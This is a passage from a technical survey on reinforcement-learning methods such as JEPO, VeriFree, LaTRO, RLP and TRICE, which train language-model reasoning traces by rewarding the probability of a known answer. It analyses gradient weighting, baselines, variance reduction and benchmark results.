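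JEPO is more useful where a verifier fails. In a training set of about 22,000 Numina problems, SymPy could not check at least 40% of the answers, such as a statement that an inequality holds for every real number. When SymPy alone graded the results, JEPO learned more slowly than training on the verifier's reward. When a language model also judged the answers that SymPy had rejected, JEPO did slightly better, especially on the problems that SymPy could not check. A hybrid method, which used the verifier's reward when at least one attempt was correct and the JEPO loss otherwise, did well on both measures.

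When trained on the same proofs in ordinary prose, models of both sizes gave held-out proofs a higher probability with JEPO than with SFT after the same number of passes through the data. Nobody graded proofs written by the models, so the result doesn't show whether JEPO helps them find proofs. The advantage also seems to need a lot of training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained for about a tenth as long, and their 3-billion-parameter Llama model ended at −1.110 nats per token with JEPO and −1.113 with SFT. By then the JEPO model's traces had shrunk from 474 tokens to 34.

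### Sampling traces with the answer in view

JEPO samples its traces from the question alone. For a hard question, few of those traces may help, a weakness that *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) calls low sampling efficiency. The alternative is a second distribution, $q(z \mid x, y)$, that writes traces after seeing the answer. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) shows how to use such traces without cheating:

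$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\, \big\|\, p_\theta(z \mid x)\big).$$

The expectation favours traces that lead to the target. The divergence penalises traces that the model would be unlikely to write from the question alone. A trace that only states "33" makes the answer nearly certain, but its penalty is large unless the model would have guessed 33 anyway.

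The bound is exact when $q$ is the posterior. In the example, the posterior average of the log-probability is −1.30 nats, and subtracting the divergence of 0.45 gives −1.75, the logarithm of the average probability. If $q$ is instead the model's own trace distribution, the divergence is zero and the bound reduces to the Jensen bound.

The policy gradient now trains $q$ to write traces that lead to the answer, while the model itself learns by supervised training on those traces and the targets that follow them. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) takes this approach and gives $q$ a hint about the answer. The paper shows that the ideal $q$ reweights the model's own traces by their probability of leading to a correct answer.

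This approach requires learning a second distribution, and Tang and colleagues consider a large posterior model a major computational overhead. TRICE avoided training such a model by approximating the posterior through sampling. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* also points out a mismatch between training and use, because the model has no answer to draw on when it meets a new question and must reason from the question alone.

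LaTRO (latent reasoning optimization), the method of Chen and colleagues, belongs to the same variational family but does not show the answer to the model that writes the traces. They begin with a separate trace writer and then, for simplicity, let the trained model fill that role. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z \mid x)\, \big\|\, p_0(z \mid x)\big),$$

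where $p_0$ is the model before training. The gradient has the same two terms as before, with the prediction term at full weight and the KL penalty included in the reward. With $\beta = 1$, the objective is a lower bound on the target's log-probability when the *original* model writes the traces and the trained model predicts from them. The experiments used 0.05 and 0.25, so the penalty was a milder restraint than the bound calls for.

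Chen and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question and tested three models on GSM8K, with these accuracies:

| Model | Before training | SFT on written solutions | LaTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 72.9% | 75.8% | 87.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 57.2% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% | 73.2% | 80.1% |

LaTRO outperformed SFT, even though only SFT used the written solutions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, LaTRO gained only about 1 point over the untrained models, which already did well. For both training methods, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best *test* accuracy, so the trained models' scores are probably somewhat too high. This affects the comparison between the two methods less than the comparison with the untrained models.

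### How much weight the prediction term gets

The weight of 1 on the prediction term follows from using a logarithm as the reward. Suppose the reward is some function $f$ of the target's probability $p$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla f(p) = f'(p)\, \nabla p = f'(p)\, p\, \nabla \log p,$$

so the prediction term has weight $f'(p)\, p$. This equals 1 for $f(p) = \log p$ and $p$ for $f(p) = p$. VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced, rewards the probability itself, and its gradient is

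$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\, \big(\nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big)\big].$$

*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) analyzes the case where the reward is the mean probability of the target's tokens. Each token's supervised gradient then has a weight proportional to that token's probability, so training concentrates on tokens the model already predicts with confidence.

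VeriFree also subtracts a baseline, but only in the trace term, so it weights that term by the advantage and the prediction term by the raw probability. A baseline leaves the trace term's average unchanged only because the model samples the trace. It must be left out of the prediction term, where the target is a fixed text and a baseline would change the expected update.

Researchers do not always give the prediction term the weight it has in the derived gradient. *RLP* drops the term by treating the gain as a constant and updating the model only through the trace's tokens. The model's predictions can still change, because the same parameters produce both the trace and the prediction, but they are not trained directly. Its models still improved on reasoning benchmarks, so the term is not essential. Gurung and Lapata freeze the predictor, so their gradient has no prediction term either. Viteri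 and colleagues include the term in Markovian training and call it the actor-reward gradient. Tang and colleagues multiply it by an adjustable coefficient. Values from 0 to 0.01 tended to work best on MATH, while values near 1 were important on Numina and on proofs.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Zhou and colleagues object to the fixed weight of 1 on the prediction term in LaTRO and in the single-trace version of JEPO. In their example, a trace ends with a total of 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. At full weight, the prediction term trains the model to answer "6" after that trace. They hypothesize that learning this mismatch between reasoning and answer promotes poor reasoning.

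A short calculation shows that the concern is reasonable. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the log-odds of the answer is $1 - p$, so the upward push on the answer is largest where the answer is least likely. For the circle problem, before averaging over the three traces, the push on the log-odds of "33" is:

| Trace | Full weight | Group version of JEPO | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.40) | 0.60 | 1.38 | 0.24 |
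| B (0.10) | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| C (0.02) | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

At full weight, the prediction term has its largest gradient after trace C, the one with the sign error. VeriFree and the group version of JEPO both give that trace almost no weight. Most of the objection doesn't apply to this version of JEPO because its weights depend on how the traces compare with one another. When every trace in a group is bad, JEPO's weights still add up to 1, but VeriFree's all shrink towards zero and the model learns almost nothing from the question.

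It is less clear whether full weight does harm in practice. In their ablation study, Zhou and colleagues vary the baseline, how the program splits the trace from the answer, and the set of accepted answers, but not this weight. They also write that methods like JEPO consistently do worse than verifier training, but the group version's results on held-out MATH problems do not fit that description.

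JEPO's best coefficients for the prediction term support the objection on MATH and contradict it on proofs. Tang and colleagues suspect that on MATH a large coefficient lets the model memorize each answer whatever the trace contains. A proof is harder to memorize, and its trace tends to be a high-level outline. The model must still turn that outline into a full proof, which the prediction term trains it to do. When Tang and colleagues removed the term, the probability of held-out proofs levelled off at a lower value.

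Kwiatkowski and colleagues worried that on long answers the prediction term might instead overpower the trace term. To test this, they first trained a model to predict the answers with traces in the context, but not to predict the traces themselves, so that it would have less left to learn from the prediction term. The traces then kept their length during reinforcement learning, but the final result was no better than SFT. An overpowering prediction term may therefore explain why the traces had shrunk, but not why longer ones failed to help.

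On MATH, the same researchers compared the log-probability reward with VeriFree's. When the models gave their most likely answers, Llama's accuracy was 43.3% with the log-probability reward and 44.2% with VeriFree's, while Qwen's was 56.8% and 56.5%. If full weight on the prediction term seriously damaged the reasoning, these differences should be larger. With randomly sampled answers, VeriFree was ahead by 7 and 9 points, but the reward for the trace also differed, so the weight on the prediction term may not be the cause.

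The ablation by Viteri and colleagues isolates the prediction term better, because it removes only that term and keeps the reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), SVAMP (short arithmetic word problems) and sums of fifteen numbers. They also tried expert iteration, which trains only on traces whose reward is well above the running average.

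| Task | Before training | Expert iteration | Trace term only | Both terms | Effect of the prediction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 61.6% | 62.2% | 57.1% | −5.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 65.6% | 79.3% | 79.9% | +0.6 |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 53.2% | 46.6% | 55.5% | +8.9 |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 38.7% | 40.7% | 42.3% | +1.6 |
| Arithmetic | 1.0% | 76.0% | 81.0% | 98.0% | +17.0 |
| Mean | 19.2% | 59.0% | 62.0% | 66.6% | +4.6 |

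Arithmetic accounts for most of the rise in the mean, and without it the average gain is 1.5 points. The changes on ARC-Challenge and SVAMP are well within the confidence intervals, which are about 5 points either way. The gains on MMLU and arithmetic and the loss on GSM8K are too large for the choice of test questions to explain. The intervals are about as wide as sampling of test questions alone would make them, so they give little indication of how much the results would vary between training runs. On Wikipedia text, the term improved the average log-probability from −2.65 to −2.56.

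The arithmetic result is hard to reconcile with a general version of the objection. Before training, the model got 1% of the sums right, so nearly all of its early traces must have led to wrong answers. Training on correct answers after those traces should have done the most damage here, but the term helped most on this task. This may be because the predictor in Markovian training does not see the question, which makes it hard to memorize answers while ignoring the trace. That would fit with what Tang and colleagues suspect about MATH, that memorization makes a large weight harmful. It does not explain the loss on GSM8K, where the predictor could not see the question either.

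The weight in Markovian training is not exactly 1, despite the equal weighting of the two losses. In the published algorithm, the gain $R_i$ of each trace becomes a standardized advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's gains and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The loss for the prediction term is $-A_i$, with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ held constant. The frozen reference score has no gradient, so differentiating leaves

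$$\nabla A_i = \frac{1}{\sigma + \epsilon}\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid z_i).$$

The trace term weights each trace by $A_i$, which has the same divisor. Standardizing therefore rescales the whole update for a question without changing the balance between its two terms. JEPO standardizes only the advantages, which changes that balance.

Markovian training changes how much each question counts. For traces A, B and C, $\sigma$ is 1.22 nats and the prediction term's weight is 0.82. If the three probabilities were 0.021, 0.020 and 0.019, $\sigma$ would be 0.04 and the weight about 24. A question on which all traces fail about equally therefore gets a very large push towards its answer, while VeriFree would give it almost none. Viteri and colleagues also use gradient clipping, which limits the size of the resulting step.

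## Reducing the variance of the gradient

Each training step estimates the gradient from a sample, and chance enters at up to three points. The training program draws a context from the data, and the model writes a trace. When a verifier supplies the reward, the model also writes an answer $a$ for it to check. If $\hat g$ is the gradient estimate from one such draw, the law of total variance splits its variance into three parts:

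$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g \mid x]\big)}_{\text{context}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_z(\mathbb{E}[\hat g \mid x, z])\big]}_{\text{trace}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\mathrm{Var}_a(\hat g \mid x, z)\big]}_{\text{answer}}.$$

The variance of the gradient here means the sum of the variances of its components. Scoring the known answer removes the noise from sampling an answer. A baseline reduces the noise from sampling traces, which tends to grow with trace length because every token is a random draw. Including more contexts in each batch reduces the noise from sampling contexts.

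In the circle problem, suppose again that the model writes traces A, B and C a third of the time each, and that each trace has its own parameter that raises its probability and lowers those of the other two. The table shows the variance of a one-trace estimate of the trace term, divided by the squared length of the true gradient.

| Reward | No baseline | Mean reward as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 for a sampled answer | 12.0 | 9.7 |
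| Probability of the known answer | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Log-probability of the known answer | 8.5 | 1.0 |

Averaging over $N$ independent traces divides these numbers by $N$. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the gradient's length takes about 300 traces with sampled answers and no baseline, but only 25 with scored answers and a baseline. The baseline reduces the noise only slightly for the 0/1 reward, because most of that noise comes from sampling the answer. It helps most with the log-probability reward, whose average is large compared with its spread.

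Some noise remains even with a scored answer and a baseline. For $K$ equally likely traces, each with its own parameter, the ratio is $K - 2$. It is 998 for a thousand traces and zero for two, which is why the baseline of −2 removed all the noise in the earlier two-trace example. A language model's traces share parameters, so the formula does not apply directly, but a model with many ways of approaching a problem will still give noisy gradients.

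### Scoring the known answer

Suppose that a verifier accepts only one string, the target $y$. With a sampled answer, the gradient estimate is

$$\hat g_{\text{sampled}} = \mathbb{1}[a = y]\, \big(\nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla \log p_\theta(a \mid x, z)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a = y]$ is 1 if the answer matches the target and 0 otherwise. Now hold the trace fixed and average over the answers that the model might give. Only $a = y$ contributes, and it occurs with probability $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$, so

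$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[\hat g_{\text{sampled}} \mid z\big] = p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\, \big(\nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big) = \hat g_{\text{scored}}.$$

This is VeriFree's gradient. Both estimates have the same average, and the law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_{\text{sampled}}) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat g_{\text{scored}}) + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}_a(\hat g_{\text{sampled}} \mid z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathrm{Var}(\hat g_{\text{scored}}).$$

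Zhou and colleagues prove this inequality as their variance reduction theorem. Replacing an estimate with its average over one source of randomness, which statisticians call Rao–Blackwellization, never increases the variance.

Tang and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for a group of traces with a baseline. When the model samples its answers, the baseline multiplies both the answer's gradient and the trace's. Averaging over the answers removes it from the answer's gradient, because the score of a sampled answer averages to zero and the baseline comes from other traces. The baseline remains in the trace's gradient, but it now averages the other traces' probabilities instead of their 0/1 rewards. As in VeriFree, only the trace term then has a baseline.

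The proof also shows how much noise the method removes. With $p$ short for $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$, the variance due to the answer is

$$p\,(1-p)\, \big\|\nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big\|^2$$

for each trace. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at one half and vanishes when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. In the three-trace example, sampling the answer causes 81% of the variance of the 0/1 reward, so scoring helps a great deal. It would help much less if every trace ended by stating its answer, since the model would then almost always copy that answer. Phan and colleagues assume this extreme case in TRICE, on the grounds that "a good rationale should leave no ambiguity about the correct answer". Under their assumption the two variances are equal.

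Both theorems concern a reward equal to the probability itself, whose average over traces is the model's success rate under exact matching. They don't cover a log-probability reward. The logarithm changes the expected gradient, so the estimate from a sampled answer is no longer a noisier version of the same quantity. Tang and colleagues suggest that JEPO has built-in variance reduction because its gradient looks similar. They are right about the answer, but the wide range of log-probabilities can add noise to the trace term.

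Both theorems also depend on the verifier accepting only one string. Zhou and colleagues give the example of 8/5, which a mathematical checker would also accept as 1.6. Suppose that after one trace the model writes "8/5" with probability 0.3 and "1.6" with probability 0.5, and that after another it writes "8/5" with probability 0.4 and is otherwise wrong. The first trace leads to a correct answer twice as often, but scoring only "8/5" favours the second. In such cases, training on the scored reward optimizes a different objective, however low the reward's variance. Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable answers would fix this exactly, but as Tang and colleagues explain, it takes a lot of computation because the program would have to list them all.

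As a partial remedy, Zhou and colleagues used a trained 8-billion-parameter model to sample answers to the MATH problems, kept those that a checker accepted, and added them to the reference answers. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the extended set did slightly better on mathematics benchmarks than one trained on the original set. For their main experiments, they kept only answers shorter than seven tokens, which probably limits the number of ways to write each one.

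The VeriFree paper also compares its method with training on the judgments of a separate verifier model. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, VeriFree reached higher accuracy in fewer steps on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and finished at 67.2% against 65.9%. The paper attributes the faster learning to lower gradient variance. This may be correct, but the runs also differed in other ways. The verifier-based reward penalized wrong formatting and answers of the wrong length, and the verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, could make mistakes. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the two methods finished nearly level, at 46.9% and 47.0%.

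### Comparing traces for the same context

Researchers call the average reward of the other $G - 1$ traces in a group a leave-one-out baseline. With this baseline, the advantage of trace $i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

If $\bar r$ is the mean of the whole group, the other rewards add up to $G \bar r - r_i$. Substituting this gives

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{G \bar r - r_i}{G - 1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\, (r_i - \bar r).$$

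VeriFree and JEPO use the leave-one-out form, and *RLP* subtracts the group mean and multiplies by $G/(G-1)$. In the three-trace example, the log-probabilities of the other two traces average −3.11 for A, −2.41 for B and −1.61 for C. Subtracting these averages from each trace's own log-probability gives advantages of 2.19, 0.11 and −2.30. The deviations from the group mean are 1.46, 0.07 and −1.54, and multiplying them by 3/2 gives the same advantages apart from rounding.

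Without the factor, each trace's own reward would be part of its baseline, and the gradient estimate would shrink to $1 - 1/G$ of its proper size on average. That is two thirds for a group of three and 94% for a group of 16. The expected direction would stay the same, so a higher learning rate could compensate.

The factor is familiar from elementary statistics. Because the score averages to zero, the policy gradient equals the covariance between the reward and the score, and the group's estimate of it is

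$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^G A_i\, \nabla \log p_\theta(z_i \mid x) = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{i=1}^G (r_i - \bar r)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(z_i \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the usual sample covariance, with $G - 1$ in the denominator to correct for using the sample's own mean. *RLP* proves that the estimate is unbiased, but only for the trace term. The method drops the prediction term, so its update is a biased estimate of the full gradient of the expected gain.

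Zhou and colleagues removed the leave-one-out baseline from VeriFree in an ablation with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro stayed lower than the full method's throughout training and ended more than 3% below it, and they observed that the model converged prematurely. A likely reason is that VeriFree's rewards are never negative. Without a baseline, each update pushes the model towards the traces it happened to sample, even poor ones, so it can settle on them early.

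### How many traces to sample

A leave-one-out baseline is noisy because it averages only $G - 1$ rewards. If the rewards for a context have variance $\sigma^2$, the advantages have variance $\sigma^2 G/(G-1)$. This is $2\sigma^2$ for a group of two traces, about $1.33\sigma^2$ for a group of four and about $1.07\sigma^2$ for a group of 16.

Larger groups also leave room for fewer contexts when the total number of traces is fixed. Let $\sigma_x^2$ be the variance due to the context and $\sigma_z^2$ the variance due to a single trace. If a batch has $N$ traces in groups of $G$, and the noise is large compared with the gradient, the variance of the batch's estimate is roughly

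$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(G\, \sigma_x^2 + \frac{G}{G-1}\, \sigma_z^2\Big).$$

This is smallest at $G = 1 + \sigma_z / \sigma_x$. For example, if the trace noise has three times the standard deviation of the context noise, the best group size is four.

Batch composition varies widely between papers. Zhou and colleagues use 16 questions with 8 traces each, and Tang and colleagues use 64 or 128 questions with 4 traces each, depending on model size. *RLP* uses 512 contexts with 16 traces each. The published algorithm for Markovian training fills each batch with copies of a single question, so averaging over the batch does not reduce the context noise.

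The experiments in *RLP* include a direct test of group size on Qwen3-1.7B, which had an overall score of 34.03% before training:

| Traces per context | Extra variance from the noisy baseline | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 41.38% |
| 8 | 14% | 41.95% |
| 16 | 7% | 42.17% |
| 32 | 3% | 41.75% |

Groups of four achieve 90% of the improvement from groups of 16, which fits the rapid fall in the baseline's extra variance as groups grow. The drop of 0.42 points from groups of 16 to groups of 32 is weak evidence that very large groups are harmful, because it comes mainly from a loss of 2.13 points on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test with 198 questions, where 2.13 points is about four questions.

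JEPO's improvement from one to eight traces is harder to interpret, because adding traces also tightens its bound, which changes the objective as well as the noise. Tang and colleagues note that the trace term of the group bound tends to become noisier as the group grows, because one shared score multiplies the gradients of all the traces. To counter this, they subtract, for each trace, the score that the group would have without it.

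### Why a shared reference score cancels

Comparing traces within a group has an awkward consequence for predictive gain. Write $\ell_i$ for the log-probability of the target after trace $i$ and $s$ for a reference score that the whole group shares. The gain is $r_i = \ell_i - s$ and the group mean is $\bar r = \bar\ell - s$, so

$$r_i - \bar r = (\ell_i - s) - (\bar\ell - s) = \ell_i - \bar\ell.$$

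The reference score cancels out of the advantages. In the circle problem, the advantages are 2.19, 0.11 and −2.30 whether the reference is −3.00 nats, −10 nats or omitted.

The algorithm published in *RLP* scores the next token once per context with the moving copy of the model, subtracts that score from the token's log-probability after each trace, and then subtracts the group mean. The score is the same for every trace in the group, so subtracting the mean cancels it, and the traces are trained on the plain log-probability of the next token. Leaving out the copy would produce the same updates and save the memory for a second set of parameters.

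The paper justifies the lagged copy as a way to prevent degenerate strategies, stabilize training and keep the gains from inflating artificially. These arguments are reasonable for the raw gain but do not apply to the group's advantages. If a model becomes worse at predicting without a trace while its predictions with traces stay the same, every gain in a group rises by the same amount and no advantage changes. Setting the copy's update rate to 0.999 therefore cannot have affected the reported results, unless the code differs from the published algorithm.

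The cancellation also means that the update does not depend on whether the gains are positive. *RLP* gives an example of four equally likely traces that all make the prediction worse, with gains of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30 nats. Their advantages are −0.33, −0.07, 0.07 and 0.33. An update raises the probability of the least harmful trace from 0.25 to 0.29 and the expected gain from −0.550 to −0.528 nats.

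The paper is right that this is progress. In the following rounds of its example, the best trace's gain rises to 0.05, but the paper assumes these values rather than deriving them from the update. The algorithm also requires every trace to have at least one token, so the model cannot predict without a trace. When every trace makes the prediction worse, comparing them only helps identify the least harmful one.

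The baseline also cancels in Markovian training. Viteri and colleagues describe the frozen model's score as a local baseline, which they subtract before standardizing the rewards within the batch. Since all the traces in the batch answer the same question, this score is the same for every trace, so subtracting the batch mean removes it and the standard deviation doesn't change. The quality of the frozen model's trace therefore doesn't affect the update. The frozen model still influences training through the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model's traces close to those the frozen model would write.

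A reference score does affect training when the program compares rewards from different contexts. Suppose a batch has one trace for each of two contexts, and the targets have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 with or without a trace, or log-probabilities of −0.1 and −6.9 nats. Against the batch average of −3.5, the trace for the easy context gets an advantage of 3.4 and the trace for the hard one gets −3.4, although neither trace changed the probability of its target. With a no-trace reference, both gains are zero and so are both advantages. The reference acts as a context-dependent baseline, which is valid because it does not depend on the sampled trace.

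The reference also affects training when a method uses thresholds. Quiet-STaR excludes negative rewards, and VR-CLI converts the improvement into one of four reward levels, so changing the reference can change which traces the model learns from. A program could also use the reference to discard contexts in which no trace helps. Researchers also need the reference to report whether reasoning improved the predictions, because the advantages in a group add up to zero however good or bad its traces are.

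### Dividing by the standard deviation

Predictive gains vary much more in size than 0/1 rewards. A trace that leaves the target with a probability of one in a million can dominate the update for its group, and perhaps for the whole batch. JEPO therefore divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's advantages and clips the result to the range from −1 to 1:

$$\tilde A_i = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{A_i}{\mathrm{std}(A)},\, -1,\, 1\Big).$$

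Tang and colleagues apply this step to their verifier-based baseline too, but they consider it especially important for JEPO because of the wider range of its advantages. Applied to the single-trace version of the reward, it has the following effect on three different groups:

| Probabilities of the target | Advantages (nats) | After division | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.02 | 2.19, 0.11, −2.30 | 1.19, 0.06, −1.25 | 1, 0.06, −1 |
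| 0.40, 0.10, 0.000001 | 7.14, 5.06, −12.21 | 0.82, 0.58, −1.41 | 0.82, 0.58, −1 |
| 0.021, 0.020, 0.019 | 0.07, 0.00, −0.08 | 1.21, 0.02, −1.23 | 1, 0.02, −1 |

Scaling helps in the second group, where the disastrous trace has an advantage of −12.21 nats but counts no more than an ordinary bad trace after scaling. It still affects the other traces, though. The middle trace has the same probability as in the first group, but its advantage rises from 0.06 to 0.58 because it compares well with the disastrous one.

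The three traces in the third group are almost equally useless, yet after division by the standard deviation they produce nearly the same update as the first group, where the best trace makes the answer 20 times more likely than the worst one does. The division roughly multiplies each context's gradient by $1/\sigma$, so the expected update no longer follows the gradient of the average reward. Contexts where the choice of trace hardly matters gain influence relative to those where it matters a lot.

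This bias can be much larger for predictive gain than for a 0/1 reward. In a group of eight with a 0/1 reward, the standard deviation is 0.50 when half the answers are correct and 0.33 when only one is, so the weights of these two groups differ by a factor of 1.5. Groups with identical rewards contribute nothing. Log-probabilities are almost never identical, and their standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero. If a word is easy to predict whatever the trace contains, the tiny differences between traces may come only from their wording, and dividing by the standard deviation scales them up to a full-sized update.

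VeriFree and *RLP* do not divide by the standard deviation, so groups with nearly equal rewards have little effect on their updates. VeriFree has less need to divide because its rewards lie between 0 and 1. *RLP*'s losses have no such bound, but it limits how far a single update can change the probability of each trace token.

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels any constant factor in the rewards, just as subtracting the mean cancels any constant term. With a single-trace reward, first dividing the log-probability by the target's length therefore does not change the trace term. It does change JEPO's group bound, which averages probabilities before taking the logarithm. Tang and colleagues found that JEPO did not work well on proofs when they divided by length.

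### TRICE

TRICE reduces variance by keeping old traces. Phan and colleagues want to maximize $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer averaged over traces. When each trace leads to exactly one answer, the gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x, y)}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big].$$

The average is over the posterior, which in this case is the model's own distribution restricted to traces with the correct answer. For a hard question, the model may need many attempts to produce even one such trace. TRICE spreads the attempts over the whole of training:

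1. Before training, the program stores one trace for each question. A prompt that includes the answer may help the model write it.
2. At each step, the program draws a small batch of questions.
3. The model writes one new trace for each question without seeing the answer.
4. If the new trace leads to the correct answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored trace stays.
5. The program raises the probability of the stored traces, leaving out any that do not lead to the correct answer.

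This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a difficult distribution by repeatedly making random changes to a current sample. If the model did not change, the stored traces would eventually follow the posterior, but in practice they lag behind it. If the model solves a question with probability $\pi$, the stored trace for that question changes about once every $1/\pi$ attempts.

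On most tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of 27 difficult reasoning tasks, the model trained for 500 steps on batches of 32 from a set of 150 questions. Each question came up about 107 times, so a question the model solved 1% of the time would get a new trace about once in the run. Phan and colleagues expect the resulting bias to shrink as accuracy rises and the learning rate falls.

The stored traces do not solve the problem of noise on easy questions. Once the model answers nearly every question correctly, the true gradient is close to zero, but each step still pushes the model towards whichever correct traces it has just written. Phan and colleagues therefore subtract a control variate, a random quantity with an average of zero that rises and falls with the estimate. They use the score of the new trace $\tilde z$ multiplied by a number $\beta$. With $z$ for the stored trace,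 the estimate becomes

$$\hat g = \begin{cases} (1 - \beta)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tilde z \mid x) & \text{if the new trace is correct,} \\ \nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x) - \beta\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tilde z \mid x) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward and a baseline of $\beta$ would give an update of $(1-\beta)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tilde z \mid x)$ for a correct trace and $-\beta\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tilde z \mid x)$ for a wrong one. TRICE differs only in that the model also learns from the stored trace when the new one fails. This makes hard questions count for more. The average REINFORCE update is the gradient of the success probability $\pi$, which equals $\pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ and is tiny when the model rarely succeeds. The average TRICE update is $\nabla \log \pi$, provided that the stored traces follow the posterior.

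A good value for $\beta$ is the success probability $\pi$. The program estimates it from the success rate on the *other* questions in the batch, so that $\beta$ is independent of the trace it multiplies. Let $v_+$ be the variance of the score among correct traces and $v$ its variance among all new traces. For each component of the gradient, Phan and colleagues derive

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = (1 - 2\beta\pi)\, v_+ + \beta^2 v.$$

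If the two variances are equal and $\beta = \pi$, this simplifies to $(1 - \pi^2)\, v_+$. Compared with $\beta = 0$, the control variate then removes 25% of the variance when the model is right 50% of the time, 81% when it is right 90% of the time, and 98% when it is right 99% of the time. Even if the two variances differ, the remaining variance is still proportional to $1 - \pi$ near perfect accuracy.

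The variance thus falls to zero as the model improves, but the true gradient shrinks too. The gradient's length is roughly proportional to $1 - \pi$ and the standard deviation of the estimate is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\pi}$, so the noise still grows relative to the gradient, but more slowly than it would without the control variate. In practice, the control variate keeps random updates from disturbing a model that already answers correctly.

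The benefit is smaller when a trace does not fully determine the target. In that case the program accepts a new trace with probability

$$\min\Big(1,\, \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, \tilde z)}{p_\theta(y \mid x, z)}\Big).$$

If trace A is stored, the program would always accept another copy of A, but would accept trace B only 25% of the time and trace C 5% of the time. Phan and colleagues give the example of summarizing a text, where several good outlines lead to different summaries. The acceptance rate may then stay well below 1 even for an excellent model, so the control variate has only a modest effect. The rate can be even lower for long targets. If a proof is 10 nats more probable given the stored trace than given a new one, the program accepts the new trace about once in 22,000 tries.

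Phan and colleagues tested TRICE with and without the control variate on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They trained only a sequence of vectors placed before the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. Some runs started from traces the model had generated, and others from human-written examples. The table gives accuracy when the model chose its most likely tokens.

| Test | Starting examples | Without control variate | With control variate |
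|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Model-written | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| BBH | Human-written | 73.4% | 76.7% |
| GSM8K | Model-written | 72.8% | 74.7% |

This comparison isolates the effect of variance better than the one between VeriFree and a verifier, because the control variate leaves the average update unchanged. Training also sped up most towards its end, when the model was most accurate, as the theory predicts. In the BBH runs with model-written examples, however, accuracy rose on 18 tasks, fell on 7 and stayed the same on 2. Accuracy on one task, which requires working out who is telling the truth, rose from 51% to 99% and accounts for over a third of the average gain.

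The same experiments included a simpler method that samples four new traces per question and learns from the correct ones. To keep the compute per step equal, Phan and colleagues used a quarter as many questions per batch. Fewer questions per batch mean more context noise, and training accuracy rose much more slowly than with TRICE. The simpler method also scored lower than TRICE on BBH, at 64.6%, but it scored higher on GSM8K, at 77.9% against 74.7%.

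## Assigning credit to the tokens of a trace

Comparing the traces in a group shows which of them worked better, but not which parts made the difference. In the trace term, a single advantage $A(z)$ multiplies the gradient of every token. For a trace of $T$ tokens, the estimate is

$$\hat g = A(z) \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad s_t = \nabla \log p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}).$$

A positive advantage makes every token in the trace more likely, and a negative one makes them all less likely. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) points out that a pivotal deduction and stylistic filler therefore receive the same advantage. The prediction term, which needs no sampling once the trace is fixed, does not have this problem.

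### Why longer traces give noisier gradients

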